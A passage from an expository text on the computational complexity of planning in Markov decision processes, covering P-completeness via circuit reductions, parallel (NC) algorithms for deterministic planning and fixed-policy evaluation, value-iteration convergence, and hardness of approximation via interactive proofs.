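$$(\bar{x} \text{ OR } \bar{y}) \text{ AND } z,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is an ordinary input with the value false and $\bar{y}$ is one with the value true. In the MDP, the coin at the AND gate leads either to $z$, which is free, or to the OR gate, from which the planner moves to $\bar{y}$, which is free too. The cost is 0, as it should be for a true circuit.

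Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, get the same effect inside the MDP. They use two states for each gate, one for when the planner has passed an even number of NOT gates and one for an odd number. After an odd number, the rules reverse, so the planner chooses at AND gates, a coin flip determines the move at OR gates, and the planner must avoid the true inputs.

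### Shared gates and small memory

In the first example, $x_2$ is an input to both OR gates, but the MDP needs only one state for it because the future cost from $x_2$ does not depend on how the process reached it. This Markov property keeps the MDP small. A chain of 31 gates in which each gate after the first takes both inputs from the previous gate has $2^{30}$ routes through it, about a billion, but the MDP needs only 31 states to represent it.

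The reduction would prove much less without sharing. If each gate fed only one other, the circuit would be a tree, and some trees are easy to evaluate in parallel. Greenlaw and colleagues give the example of balanced trees, for which logarithmic depth is enough.

It remains to check that the translation needs only logarithmic memory. In the encoding that Greenlaw and colleagues use, a circuit is a list of equal blocks of bits, one for each gate. For a circuit of a million gates, each block has 42 bits: two for the type of gate and 20 for the number of each of its two inputs. (For an input gate, the block contains its value instead.)

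The translating program needs only a gate's block to write that gate's row of the MDP table. It goes through all the entries $p_{ij}^k$ in order and writes 0, ½ or 1 depending on whether $j$ is an input of gate $i$ and on the type of gate $i$. The table for a million gates has about two trillion entries, but the program needs only around a hundred bits of memory to store the current state, next state and decision, its place in the input and the current block.

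Removing the NOT gates also takes only logarithmic space. Greenlaw and colleagues number the two versions of gate $i$ as $2i+2$ and $2i+3$, so the program can compute the new numbers from the old ones without reading the rest of the circuit. Combining log-space reductions gives another log-space reduction, so this completes the proof for the finite-horizon problem.

Together with Ladner's translation, the reduction turns a run of any polynomial-time program into a planning problem. Unlike the pump problem, the resulting MDP has a state for every gate in a huge circuit, its planner never returns to a state before the end, and almost nothing in it has a cost. An MDP like this may never arise in factory planning.

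### Discounted and average costs

The discounted problem needs no new construction. The planner still reaches an input and then stays in the end state for free, so the infinite sum of costs contains at most one payment. If the circuit is true, the optimal cost is 0 as before. If it is false, the planner might have to pay later, and discounting makes the payment smaller, but it can't make it zero. In the first example, the planner reaches the input after two moves, so the optimal cost is

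$$\tfrac12\gamma^2 = \tfrac12 \cdot 0.81 = 0.405$$

at $\gamma = 0.9$.

For the average-cost problem, the end state has to go. A planner who pays 1 once and nothing ever after has a long-run average of 0, so every circuit would look true. Instead, the planner returns from each input to the output gate and starts again. If the circuit is true, the planner can go round forever without paying. If it is false, each round costs at least $2^{-d}$ on average and takes at most $d+1$ steps, so the average cost per step is at least

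$$\frac{2^{-d}}{d+1}.$$

A round in the first example takes three steps and costs ½ on average, so the optimal average cost is 1/6 per step. In other circuits, rounds can differ in length because some routes to the inputs are shorter than others, but this doesn't affect whether the average cost is zero. To make the rounds equal, the reduction can start from circuits in which every wire runs from one layer to the next. Greenlaw and colleagues show that the circuit value problem is still P-complete for these circuits.

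### Why all three problems are in P

P-completeness also requires that the problems be in P. For a finite horizon, Bellman's method runs in polynomial time unless the input gives a huge horizon in a few digits. Each step adds only a limited number of digits to the numbers in the calculation.

Littman and colleagues write the discounted problem as a linear program, with one variable $v_i$ for each state:

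$$\text{maximise } \sum_i v_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i \le c_i^k + \gamma \sum_j p_{ij}^k v_j \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } k.$$

Each constraint reflects that the optimal cost from state $i$ is at most the cost of making decision $k$ now and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal costs satisfy all the constraints, and no feasible solution exceeds them in any state, so maximising the sum of the variables sets each one to the optimal cost for its state. With $n$ states and $m$ decisions there are $n$ variables and $nm$ constraints, so Khachiyan's algorithm finds the optimal costs in polynomial time. A similar linear program solves the average-cost problem.

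In the linear program for a circuit's MDP, an OR gate $g$ with inputs $a$ and $b$ gives two constraints, $v_g \le \gamma v_a$ and $v_g \le \gamma v_b$. An AND gate gives one, $v_g \le \tfrac{\gamma}{2}(v_a + v_b)$. The theorem therefore also implies the result of Dobkin and colleagues that linear programming is P-hard, because a fast parallel algorithm for linear programming could evaluate the circuit by solving this program. Littman and colleagues point out that a fast parallel algorithm for either planning or linear programming would give one for the other.

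The 1985 report also asked for a "clean" polynomial algorithm for MDPs. Khachiyan's algorithm is not very clean, because longer numbers make it perform more arithmetic operations and make each one slower, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. An algorithm is called strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. For decades nobody knew a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming in general. According to Kalai (2026) in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, OpenAI released one on November 24, 2026. Littman and colleagues had already observed that a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming would give one for MDPs.

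The new algorithm does not weaken the 1987 theorem, because strong polynomiality limits the total number of operations but not how many of them must happen in sequence. Planning is P-complete even when the numbers are short, since the only numbers in the finite-horizon reduction are 0, ½, 1 and the horizon.

### A fixed discount factor and a shrinking gap

The discounted reduction works for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so planning is P-complete even if $\gamma$ is fixed in advance. At $\gamma = ½$, the effective horizon is only two steps, and a cost of 1 incurred 20 steps from now is discounted to less than a millionth. A planner still can't ignore the deeper layers of the circuit, because it must decide whether the optimal cost is exactly 0, and a false input even in the thousandth layer makes that cost positive.

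The price of this is that the cost of a false circuit can be tiny. Each move towards a false input multiplies the cost by $\gamma$, and a coin can halve the probability of making that move. The discounted cost of a false circuit of depth $d$ is therefore at least

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)^d.$$

A chain of AND gates reaches this bound if the first gate has one false and one true input, and each later gate combines the previous gate's output with another true input. The planner starts at the last gate and incurs a cost only if every coin flip leads toward the false input. With 50 gates and $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal cost is $0.45^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-18}$. If the false input were true, the cost would be 0, so an approximate answer could easily miss the difference. An exact method can easily distinguish the two cases because the cost is a fraction whose denominator, $20^{50}$,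 has only 66 digits.

Lusena and colleagues bound the undiscounted gap more crudely, using the number of gates instead of the depth. For the six-gate example, their bound is 1/64, the depth-based bound is ¼, and the actual gap is ½. Both bounds shrink exponentially as circuits grow.

The gap shrinks because coins, rather than an opponent, choose the moves at AND gates. An opponent trying to maximize the planner's cost would move to a false input whenever there was one, so every false circuit would have the full cost of 1. When only one input is false, a coin picks it half the time, which keeps the cost above zero but can halve it at every AND gate. Replacing the coins with an opponent would make the problem a game, and such games can also be P-complete. In one that Greenlaw and colleagues list, two players take turns moving along the arrows of a network without loops, and a player who cannot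 move loses. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is P-complete.

Kalai also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in zero-sum games with both chance moves and an opponent, provided that both players see everything that happens. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent never moves, so the 1987 theorem makes these games P-complete too. Planning with neither an opponent nor chance moves is in NC.

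## Why planning without chance, or without choice, parallelises

In the reduction from circuits, the planner's decisions act as OR gates and the coin flips act as AND gates. Without coin flips, the reduction could translate only circuits of OR gates, which output true exactly when a chain of wires connects the output to a true input. Without decisions, it could translate only circuits of AND gates, which output true when no chain of wires connects the output to a false input. Checking for such a chain is in NC, so neither restricted reduction shows that planning is hard to parallelise.

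Planning without chance and planning without choice are both in NC, and the same method, doubling the number of steps, solves both. The argument so far doesn't show this, because a general MDP has costs everywhere and probabilities other than ½.

### Planning without chance

Suppose that if the owner carries on, a good pump is always worn the next day and a worn pump is always broken the next day. The costs stay the same. Every decision then leads to one known state, so the MDP is a network of states joined by arrows, and each arrow has a cost. A plan for $T$ days is a route of $T$ arrows, and the planner wants the cheapest route.

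Let $M(i,j)$ be the lowest cost of getting from state $i$ to state $j$ in one day, or $\infty$ if no decision does it. With rows and columns in the order good, worn, broken,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & \infty \\ 4 & \infty & 1 \\ 10 & \infty & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A two-day route from $i$ to $j$ passes through some state $z$ after the first day, so its lowest cost is

$$M^2(i,j) = \min_z \big[\, M(i,z) + M(z,j) \,\big].$$

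This is the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices, with a minimum in place of the sum and addition in place of multiplication. The cheapest way from good to broken in two days, for example, goes through worn and costs 0 + 1 = 1. The same rule turns two copies of the two-day table into a four-day table, and two copies of that into an eight-day table:

$$M^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 & 1 \\ 8 & 4 & 7 \\ 14 & 10 & 12 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
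M^4 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 8 & 5 \\ 12 & 8 & 9 \\ 18 & 14 & 15 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
M^8 = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 16 & 13 \\ 20 & 16 & 17 \\ 26 & 22 & 23 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The smallest number in each row of $M^8$ is the value of that state with eight days left: 13 for good, 16 for worn and 22 for broken. Bellman's method gives the same values but takes eight rounds instead of the three needed to compute $M^8$. Starting with a good pump, the owner services it every second day but lets it break on the last day, which costs 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 13.

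*Temporal Parallelisation of Dynamic Programming and Linear Quadratic Control* (2021) derives this speedup from the fact that the combination rule is associative. It uses a parallel scan, a standard method that computes all the running totals of a sequence together, to find the values for every number of days left in about $\log T$ steps. Separate processors can then work out the decisions for all the days at the same time.

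The costs may also change from day to day. The planner then has $T$ different matrices and multiplies neighbouring ones in pairs. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ additions, which can all be done at once, followed by about $\log_2 n$ rounds of pairwise minimums. The whole computation has depth about $\log T \cdot \log n$ and uses about $n^3T/2$ processors.

For 1,000 states and 1,024 days, this takes about 110 steps, compared with about 11,000 for Bellman's method. But it requires about 500 billion processors, and the total number of additions rises from about a billion to about a trillion. A planner with a thousand processors would finish sooner with Bellman's method.

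The states can also be continuous, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. A function of two states then replaces the matrix, and doubling is practical if such functions have short descriptions that stay short when two functions are combined. This is the case when the motion is linear and the costs are quadratic. *Temporal parallelisation of continuous-time maximum-a-posteriori trajectory estimation* (2025) treats finding the most probable path behind a series of noisy measurements as a control problem, and uses the same kind of scan to make the computation time logarithmic in the number of steps.

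### Loops and endless horizons

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning without chance can be done very fast in parallel under all three criteria. For the two infinite-horizon criteria, the proof uses the fact that a planner with finitely many states must eventually return to one of them and can then repeat the same loop forever.

Under the average-cost criterion, the cost of reaching the loop stops mattering in the long run. The planner wants the loop with the lowest cost per step. The pump has four:

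| Loop | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| service a good pump every day | 4 |
| good, worn, service | 2 |
| good, worn, broken, service | 3⅔ |
| leave a broken pump idle | 6 |

A parallel machine computes $M, M^2, \dots, M^n$ with a scan instead of listing the loops, since a large network may have exponentially many. The diagonal entry $M^k(i,i)$ is the lowest cost of a $k$-step route from state $i$ back to itself. The machine divides each of these entries by $k$ and takes the smallest result over all $k$ and all states that the planner can reach. The computation has a depth of about $(\log n)^2$ and uses about $n^4$ processors.

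Bellman's method can also find the best loop, though more slowly in the worst case. Madani (2002) proved in *Polynomial Value Iteration Algorithms for Deterministic MDPs* that it may need about $n^2$ rounds, and that a small modification reduces this to about $n$. In Madani's experiments on random networks with few arrows, the number of rounds seemed to grow only like $\log n$, so even the ordinary method would be fast in parallel on such networks.

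With discounting, the route to the loop matters too. If the planner takes $k$ steps to reach a loop of $\ell$ steps, the total cost is

$$\text{cost of the route} + \gamma^k \cdot \frac{\text{cost of one lap}}{1-\gamma^\ell},$$

where both costs include the discounting from their own first step. Starting with a broken pump and $\gamma = 0.9$, the best plan is to repair it for 10 and then service it whenever it is worn. One lap of that loop costs $0 + 0.9 \cdot 4 = 3.6$, so the total is $10 + 0.9 \cdot 3.6/0.19$, or about 27.1. A parallel machine finds the cheapest discounted route of every length up to $n$ between every two states. To join a route to the end of one with $k$ steps, it multiplies the second route's cost by $\gamma^k$. It then tries every combination of route and loop at once.

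*Discounted Deterministic Markov Decision Processes and Discounted All-Pairs Shortest Paths* (Madani, Thorup and Zwick, 2010) gives a single-processor algorithm that solves the discounted problem in about $mn$ steps, where $m$ here is the number of arrows. The parallel method does much more total work.

Loops also help with extremely long finite horizons. Squaring $M$ a hundred times covers a horizon of $10^{30}$ days. But if the horizon has as many digits as the MDP has states, the number of squarings is proportional to $n$, which is too many for NC. An algorithm can avoid these squarings because a very long lowest-cost route repeats one loop for nearly all its length. For the scheduled pump, starting from good, the lowest cost over an even number of days $T$ is $2T - 3$, because the owner repeats the two-day loop until the last two days and then skips the final service.

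Suppose the best loop that a route can join has $\ell$ steps. Among any $\ell$ other loops in the route, some have lengths that add up to a multiple of $\ell$, and the planner can replace these with laps of the best loop without increasing the route's cost. After enough replacements, only polynomially many steps lie outside the best loop, including those needed to keep the route connected. A parallel machine can examine every possible number of these steps at once and calculate the cost of the laps of the best loop by multiplication.

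### Evaluating a fixed policy

Now let the pump wear out at random again, but suppose the owner has already settled on servicing it unless it is good. Bellman's equation loses its minimum and becomes

$$v_t = c + P\,v_{t-1},$$

where $v_t$ lists the expected costs over $t$ days, $c$ lists the costs of the policy's decisions and $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities. Substituting the equation into itself gives

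$$v_t = (c + Pc) + P^2\, v_{t-2}.$$

The two-day formula has the same form as the one-day formula, with one list of numbers and one matrix. Another substitution gives the four-day formula, and a third gives the eight-day formula. Starting from a good pump, the expected costs over one, two, four and eight days are 0, 2, 4.5 and about 9.78. The matrices here multiply in the ordinary way, but the number of rounds is again logarithmic in the horizon.

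With an infinite discounted horizon, the expected costs satisfy $v = c + \gamma P v$, or

$$(I - \gamma P)\,v = c,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. These are $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns. Gaussian elimination would remove the unknowns one at a time, but in 1976 László Csanky found a method with a depth of about $(\log n)^2$ that uses about $n^4$ processors.

Let $A = I - \gamma P$. Csanky's method first computes the powers $A, A^2, \dots, A^n$ with a scan and adds up the diagonal of each. Newton's identities turn these sums into the determinant of $A$ and the other coefficients of its characteristic polynomial. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, a matrix satisfies its own characteristic polynomial, so the inverse of $A$ can be written as a combination of its powers.

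The pump needs only two equations, because under this policy a good or worn pump never breaks. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & -0.45 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal of $A$ adds up to 1.55 and that of $A^2$ to 2.1125. The determinant is therefore $(1.55^2 - 2.1125)/2 = 0.145$, and the inverse is

$$A^{-1} = \frac{1.55\,I - A}{0.145} = \frac{1}{0.145}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.45 \\ 0.9 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}.$$

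Multiplying by the costs (0 for good and 4 for worn) gives 12.4 and 15.2, the same values that substitution gives. Csanky's method greatly magnifies rounding errors, so it is more useful for proving that the problem is in NC than for solving it on ordinary hardware. A policy's average cost can also be found by solving linear equations.

A parallel machine can therefore evaluate any one policy quickly, and could evaluate several at once. Trying all the policies that ignore the date would take $m^n$ evaluations, where $m$ is again the number of decisions. Policy iteration tries far fewer, but each new policy depends on the evaluation of the previous one.

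### Exact and approximate evaluation

Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) show in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* that, for an explicit MDP with a horizon no longer than its number of states, deciding whether a policy's expected cost is at most $B$ is complete for probabilistic logarithmic space. This class contains the questions that a program with logarithmic memory and random numbers can answer correctly with probability above ½, however small the margin. Such a program can simulate a policy because it has to store only the current state and time step. The class lies inside NC, so policy evaluation over such a horizon parallelises.

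The tiny margin makes the exact question difficult to answer by simulation. If the expected cost differs from $B$ by one part in $2^{100}$, no feasible number of simulated runs will show which is larger. Estimating the expected cost is much easier: the average of 10,000 simulated eight-day runs of the pump would usually be within a few hundredths of the true value, 9.78.

In October 2026, OpenAI proved that any problem a randomised program can solve in logarithmic space with an error probability of at most, say, one third can also be solved in logarithmic space without randomness. A program with logarithmic memory therefore no longer needs random numbers to estimate the expected cost of a fixed policy to within, for example, 1% of the largest possible total cost, provided that the horizon is polynomial in the size of the MDP.

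Fortnow (*Complexity and Lean*, Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also released a version of the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, and explains why results about complexity classes are awkward to write in it. Even an obvious step, such as comparing two strings bit by bit, needs a formal proof that a Turing machine can do this within the allowed resources.

The new proof changes little for parallel planning. These estimates were already in NC, with a depth of about $(\log n)^2$, and a deterministic log-space program gives no better general depth bound for circuits whose gates have two inputs. The improvement is that the estimate can be computed with very little memory and no chance of failing. The proof requires a margin between the two answers, so it does not cover the exact comparison with $B$.

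### Why doubling fails with both

Doubling fails when the planner has both decisions to make and chance to deal with. Take the original pump again, starting from good, and let $g$, $w$ and $b$ be the lowest expected costs from a good, worn and broken pump two days from now. The owner has six plans for the first two days:

| Plan | Total expected cost |
|---|---|
| never service | $0.5 + \tfrac14 g + \tfrac12 w + \tfrac14 b$ |
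| service on day 2 if worn | $2 + \tfrac34 g + \tfrac14 w$ |
| service on day 2 if good | $2.5 + \tfrac12 g + \tfrac14 w + \tfrac14 b$ |
| service on day 2 in any case | $4 + g$ |
| service on day 1 only | $4 + \tfrac12 g + \tfrac12 w$ |
| service on both days | $8 + g$ |

If nothing matters after the second day, so that $g = w = b = 0$, the best plan is never to service the pump. If $g = 0$, $w = 4$ and $b = 10$, the best plan is to service it on day 2 only if it is worn. If $w$ and $b$ are both 20 instead, it is best to service it on day 2 whatever its condition. The third plan is best if $g = 10$, $w = 20$ and $b = 0$, as might happen if someone were paying well for scrap. The fifth is best if $g = 10$, $w = 0$ and $b = 30$. The last plan is the only one that is never best.

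A summary of the first two days that works for any later costs must therefore cover five of the six plans. For the scheduled pump, the summary is the first row of $M^2$, which stands for $4 + g$, $4 + w$ and $1 + b$. Each plan ends in one known state, so the planner needs to keep only the cheapest plan for each end state. That leaves at most $n$ plans per starting state, however long the period. With a fixed policy, there is only one plan to describe. But when there is both choice and chance, each plan leads to its own mixture of end states, and plans with different mixtures can be best for different later costs.

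The number of such plans can grow exponentially. Suppose that chance sends the planner to one of 40 rooms, each with two exits. A plan picks one exit for each room, so there are $2^{40}$ plans, about a trillion. Each is the best plan for some set of costs at the 80 exits. A short formula still describes them all here, because the planner can take the lower-cost exit in each room and average the 40 results. With more steps, though, the formula nests averages inside minimums inside other averages, and nobody knows a general way to flatten such formulas without making them far too large. If someone found one that worked fast enough in parallel, the 1987 theorem would imply that NC = P.

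Special structure can prevent this growth. In control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, adding noise to the dynamics raises the expected cost but doesn't change the best decision in each state, so doubling still works even with both choice and chance.

For extremely long horizons, a stronger result holds that doesn't depend on NC ≠ P. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for an ordinary explicit MDP with a horizon $H$ written in binary, deciding whether a given first decision is optimal is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME contains the yes-or-no problems solvable in exponential time, and its complete problems are provably outside P.

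Suppose that some summary of a planning period always had polynomial length, and that a program could double the period and read off the best decision in polynomial time. About $\log_2 H$ doublings would then answer the question in polynomial time, which the theorem rules out. Balaji and colleagues say that long numbers are part of the difficulty, since a value can halve at every step and gain a binary digit each time. But they also note that a program can evaluate a fixed policy over such a horizon in polynomial memory, even though the numbers can become just as long.

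They found the same hardness in repeatedly applying functions made only of maximums and additions. Deterministic planning similarly uses minimums and additions, but it adds only fixed costs to the values. The harder functions can add two changing values together, which serves the same purpose as averaging over chance outcomes.

This theorem does not settle the case where the horizon is polynomial in the number of states. Such a horizon needs only about $\log n$ doublings, so a summary could grow considerably with each doubling and still end up polynomial in length. P-completeness is still the evidence against a fast parallel method for those horizons.

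The hardness for long horizons also concerns exact answers. *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H* (Tseng, 1990) had already given an approximation method for discounted problems. Even with both choice and chance, the method gets within an error of $\varepsilon$ in time proportional to $\log H$, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

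For exact answers in an explicit MDP with a finite horizon, the results are:

| | Summary of a period | Polynomial horizon | Horizon written in binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | one cost for each pair of states | in NC | in NC |
| Chance only | one matrix and one list of costs | in NC | polynomial memory is enough |
| Both | a minimum over up to exponentially many plans | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

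## How horizon, discounting and accuracy set the parallel time

The 1987 theorem is about exact answers. In the discounted version of the circuit reduction, the planner has to distinguish a cost of 0 from one that can be as small as $10^{-18}$. A factory owner, however, would accept a plan that costs slightly more than the best one. Whether such plans are also hard to find in parallel depends mainly on the effective horizon.

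### How fast value iteration converges

Suppose that every cost lies between 0 and 1 and that value iteration starts from zero in every state. After $k$ rounds it has computed $V_k$, the lowest expected discounted cost over the next $k$ days. The true value $V$ also includes the later days, which can add at most

$$\gamma^k + \gamma^{k+1} + \gamma^{k+2} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

The true value can't be lower than $V_k$, because no policy beats $V_k$ over the first $k$ days. It can't exceed $V_k$ by more than this sum either, because the planner could follow the best $k$-day plan and then do anything at all. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, value iteration therefore needs at most

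$$k = \frac{\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}}{\ln\frac{1}{\gamma}}$$

rounds, rounded up. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, $\ln(1/\gamma)$ is close to $1-\gamma$, so the number of rounds is roughly the effective horizon times a logarithm.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Rounds for values within 0.01 | Rounds for a policy within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 | 1,443 |
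| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 | 19,104 |

The number of states affects only how many parallel steps each round takes. With 1,000 states and 10 decisions, a round takes about 16 arithmetic steps if there is a processor for each of the ten million table entries. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the 66 rounds then take about 1,000 steps. With a million states, the same 66 rounds would take about 1,700 steps but would need ten trillion processors.

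The numbers don't have to get longer from round to round, because the planner can round them off. If each round adds a rounding error of at most $\delta$, the total rounding error is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, rounding to five decimal places adds a total error of less than 0.0001.

For a fixed discount factor, the allowed error can shrink as the number of states $n$ grows. An error of $1/n^2$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ takes about $19 \ln n + 22$ rounds, which is 153 for 1,000 states. If the number of decisions is polynomial in $n$, the depth is then about $(\log n)^2$. So approximate planning is in NC for every fixed $\gamma$ and every error of the form $1/n^c$, although exact planning is P-complete at the same $\gamma$. Approximate planning also stays in NC if the effective horizon grows with $n$, as long as it grows no faster than a power of $\log n$.

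### From values to decisions

The owner also needs a policy. The obvious one takes, in each state, the decision that minimises today's cost plus the discounted estimate of tomorrow's value. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the totals that the planner compares are each within $\gamma\varepsilon$ of the truth. The decision that looks best can then be worse than the best one by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. The planner may make such a mistake every day, so the whole loss is at most

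$$2\gamma\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, values within 0.01 guarantee only that the policy is within 0.18 of optimal. The last column of the table gives the number of rounds that guarantees a policy within 0.01 of optimal. This is larger than the number needed for the values, but still roughly the effective horizon times a logarithm.

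Littman and colleagues describe a stopping rule that doesn't require computing the number of rounds in advance. The planner stops once no value changes by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$ in a round, and the resulting policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal.

For the pump at $\gamma = 0.9$ with $\varepsilon = 1$, the rule stops after 32 rounds. The decisions that value iteration picks in the second round are already optimal and never change afterwards, so the rule is very cautious. The values take much longer to converge. For a good pump, the estimate is 7.38 after ten rounds and 10.66 after twenty, while the true value is 12.41. The decisions are right despite these errors because the errors are almost the same in every state, and adding the same amount to every value doesn't change which decision is cheapest.

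A planner can use this regularity to correct the values. In the tenth round, the value of a good pump rises by 0.558. If each later rise is 0.9 times the one before, the later rises add up to $0.558 \cdot 0.9/0.1$, or about 5.02. Adding this to the current value gives an estimate of 12.40 after only ten rounds. Littman and colleagues mention Dimitri Bertsekas's observation that the speed of value iteration with added error bounds depends on the discount factor and the second-largest eigenvalue of the optimal policy's transition matrix. This eigenvalue measures how slowly the influence of the starting state fades. For the pump its size is ½, so the differences between states settle by a factor of 0.45 per round instead of 0.9. When the starting state's influence fades quickly, planning may therefore need far fewer rounds than the effective horizon suggests.

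Other problems do need the full number. In an example that Littman and colleagues give, the planner can pay a single fee now or pay 1 every day from tomorrow, for ever. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the fee is 98.01 and the daily payments are worth 99, so the fee is the better choice. But after $k$ rounds value iteration has counted only $k$ of the daily payments, and it prefers them until round 459. At $\gamma = 0.999$, with the fee adjusted in the same way, it makes the wrong choice until round 6,905. (The mistake costs less than 1, which is about 1% of the total at $\gamma = 0.99$.)

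As this example shows, value iteration can be slow even when the planning problem is easy. The problem here is deterministic, so doubling solves it in a few steps.

### Why exact answers need more rounds

Value iteration can also find the exact optimum if it continues until the error is too small to make a wrong decision look best. *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H* shows that about $n \log(n\delta)/(1-\gamma)$ rounds guarantee an optimal policy, where $n$ is the number of states and $\delta$ now measures the size and precision of the numbers in the input. The factor of $n$ arises because the true values are fractions whose denominators can have a number of digits roughly proportional to $n$. The values of two decisions may therefore differ only about that many digits after the decimal point.

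With 1,000 states, whole-number costs up to 10, probabilities in tenths and $\gamma = 0.9$, an exactly optimal policy is guaranteed after about 109,000 rounds, while 88 rounds are enough to bring values within 0.01 of the optimum. Only the first number grows with the number of states, $n$. That bound may overestimate the rounds needed, as it does for the pump, but the circuit reduction makes it unlikely that a better method could remove the dependence on $n$ altogether.

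*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a similar contrast between exact and approximate planning, but for ordinary running time rather than parallel time. In its setting, the planner makes $k$ attempts and only the best one counts. The paper proves that exact planning is hard and gives an approximation method whose running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. The hard problems in the proof depend on very small differences in value, as they must, because the approximation method would solve any that depended on larger ones.

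### Crude approximation of the average cost

Finding a plan whose cost is within a given factor of the optimum is hard for the trivial reason that the optimum can be 0. The MDP for a true circuit has optimal cost 0, and any multiple of 0 is still 0, so a parallel method with such a guarantee would have to find a zero-cost plan whenever one exists.

Lusena and colleagues prove that approximating the optimum within a fixed amount is also P-hard, meaning that every problem in P reduces to it. Their proof uses very large rewards at the circuit's inputs, such as $2^8 = 256$ for a circuit of six gates and an allowed error of 1. If the rewards are restated as costs, the optimum is 0 for a true circuit and at least 4 for a false one, so an approximation within 1 is enough to tell them apart. But the allowed error is a tiny share of the largest possible cost, and that share shrinks exponentially as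 circuits grow.

Measuring the error as a share of the largest possible cost is more informative. For the average-cost problem, even getting the error down to 49% of that cost is hard in parallel. The derivation changes the average-cost version of the circuit's MDP only at false inputs. There, the planner now enters a trap, a state that has no exit and costs 1 at every step, instead of incurring a cost of 1 and restarting from the output gate.

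If the circuit is true, the optimal average cost is still 0. If the circuit has depth $d$ and is false, every trip through it has a chance of at least $2^{-d}$ of ending in the trap, whatever the planner does. The planner therefore eventually enters the trap, and every day after that costs 1, so the long-run average is 1. An estimate within 0.49 of the optimal average is enough to determine whether the circuit is true.

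In the chain of 50 AND gates, the planner takes an average of about $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ days, more than nine trillion years, to reach the trap. Half of all coin tosses lead to a true input, which sends the planner back to the start, so a trip takes about three steps on average but ends in the trap with probability $2^{-50}$. Under the average-cost criterion, costs before the trap have no effect on the result, however long the wait. Discounting gives the same result only if the effective horizon is much longer than this wait. Such a discount factor is a legal input, since about $d$ digits are enough to write it down, but it is unrealistic for a factory. This derivation shows that crude approximation is hard when the effective horizon is exponentially long. It does not settle the case of shorter horizons, such as one equal to the number of states.

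### An interactive proof as a planning problem

A theorem about interactive proofs settles the case of shorter horizons. In an interactive proof, one program, the prover, tries to convince a much weaker program, the verifier, that the answer to some question is yes. The verifier tosses coins to decide what to ask. In a public-coin proof, the prover sees the result of each toss as it happens.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) proved in *Delegating Computation* that every problem in P has a public-coin interactive proof in which the verifier runs in polynomial time and uses only logarithmic memory. If the answer is yes, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and always convinces the verifier. If the answer is no, no prover, however powerful, convinces the verifier with probability above ½. The prover and verifier exchange a polynomial number of bits.

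The theorem concerns proofs, but a planning result can be derived from it. Fix a question and treat the conversation as an MDP in which the planner plays the part of the prover:

| Interactive proof | MDP |
|---|---|
| configuration of the verifier | state |
| next symbol from the prover | decision |
| coin toss by the verifier | chance |
| limit on the verifier's running time | horizon |
| verifier ends unconvinced | cost of 1 |
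| verifier ends convinced | cost of 0 |

The verifier has only polynomially many configurations (its memory contents together with its place in the program and the input) because its memory is logarithmic, so the full table of the MDP has polynomial size. A log-space program can write this table because it only has to compute what the verifier does next from each configuration.

Seeing the current state gives the planner no information that the prover would lack, because the coins are public. With secret coins, the state would have to be partly hidden from the planner. Like the prover, the planner has to commit to each symbol before the verifier tosses the coins that test it. The derivation assumes that the verifier reads each message once, symbol by symbol, as verifiers with so little memory usually do. If the verifier could reread a long message, the state would have to include the whole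 message, and there would be far too many states.

The lowest expected cost is the probability that the verifier remains unconvinced when the prover plays optimally. It is 0 if the answer is yes and at least ½ if the answer is no. Running the proof ten times in a row, with a cost of 1 if any run fails, raises the lower bound for a no answer from ½ to above 0.999. We could therefore use a parallel method that estimated the lowest expected cost to within 0.49 to answer the original question. Since that question can come from any problem in P, approximating the lowest expected cost within a constant error is P-hard even when the horizon is polynomial.

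Goldwasser and colleagues recall that every problem with a public-coin proof and a log-space verifier is in P. When the verifier also runs in polynomial time, this follows from treating the proof as an MDP and using dynamic programming to compute the best prover's chance of success. Lusena and colleagues use the same kind of translation between proofs and planning problems for partly observed states, where the proofs cover a much larger class of problems.

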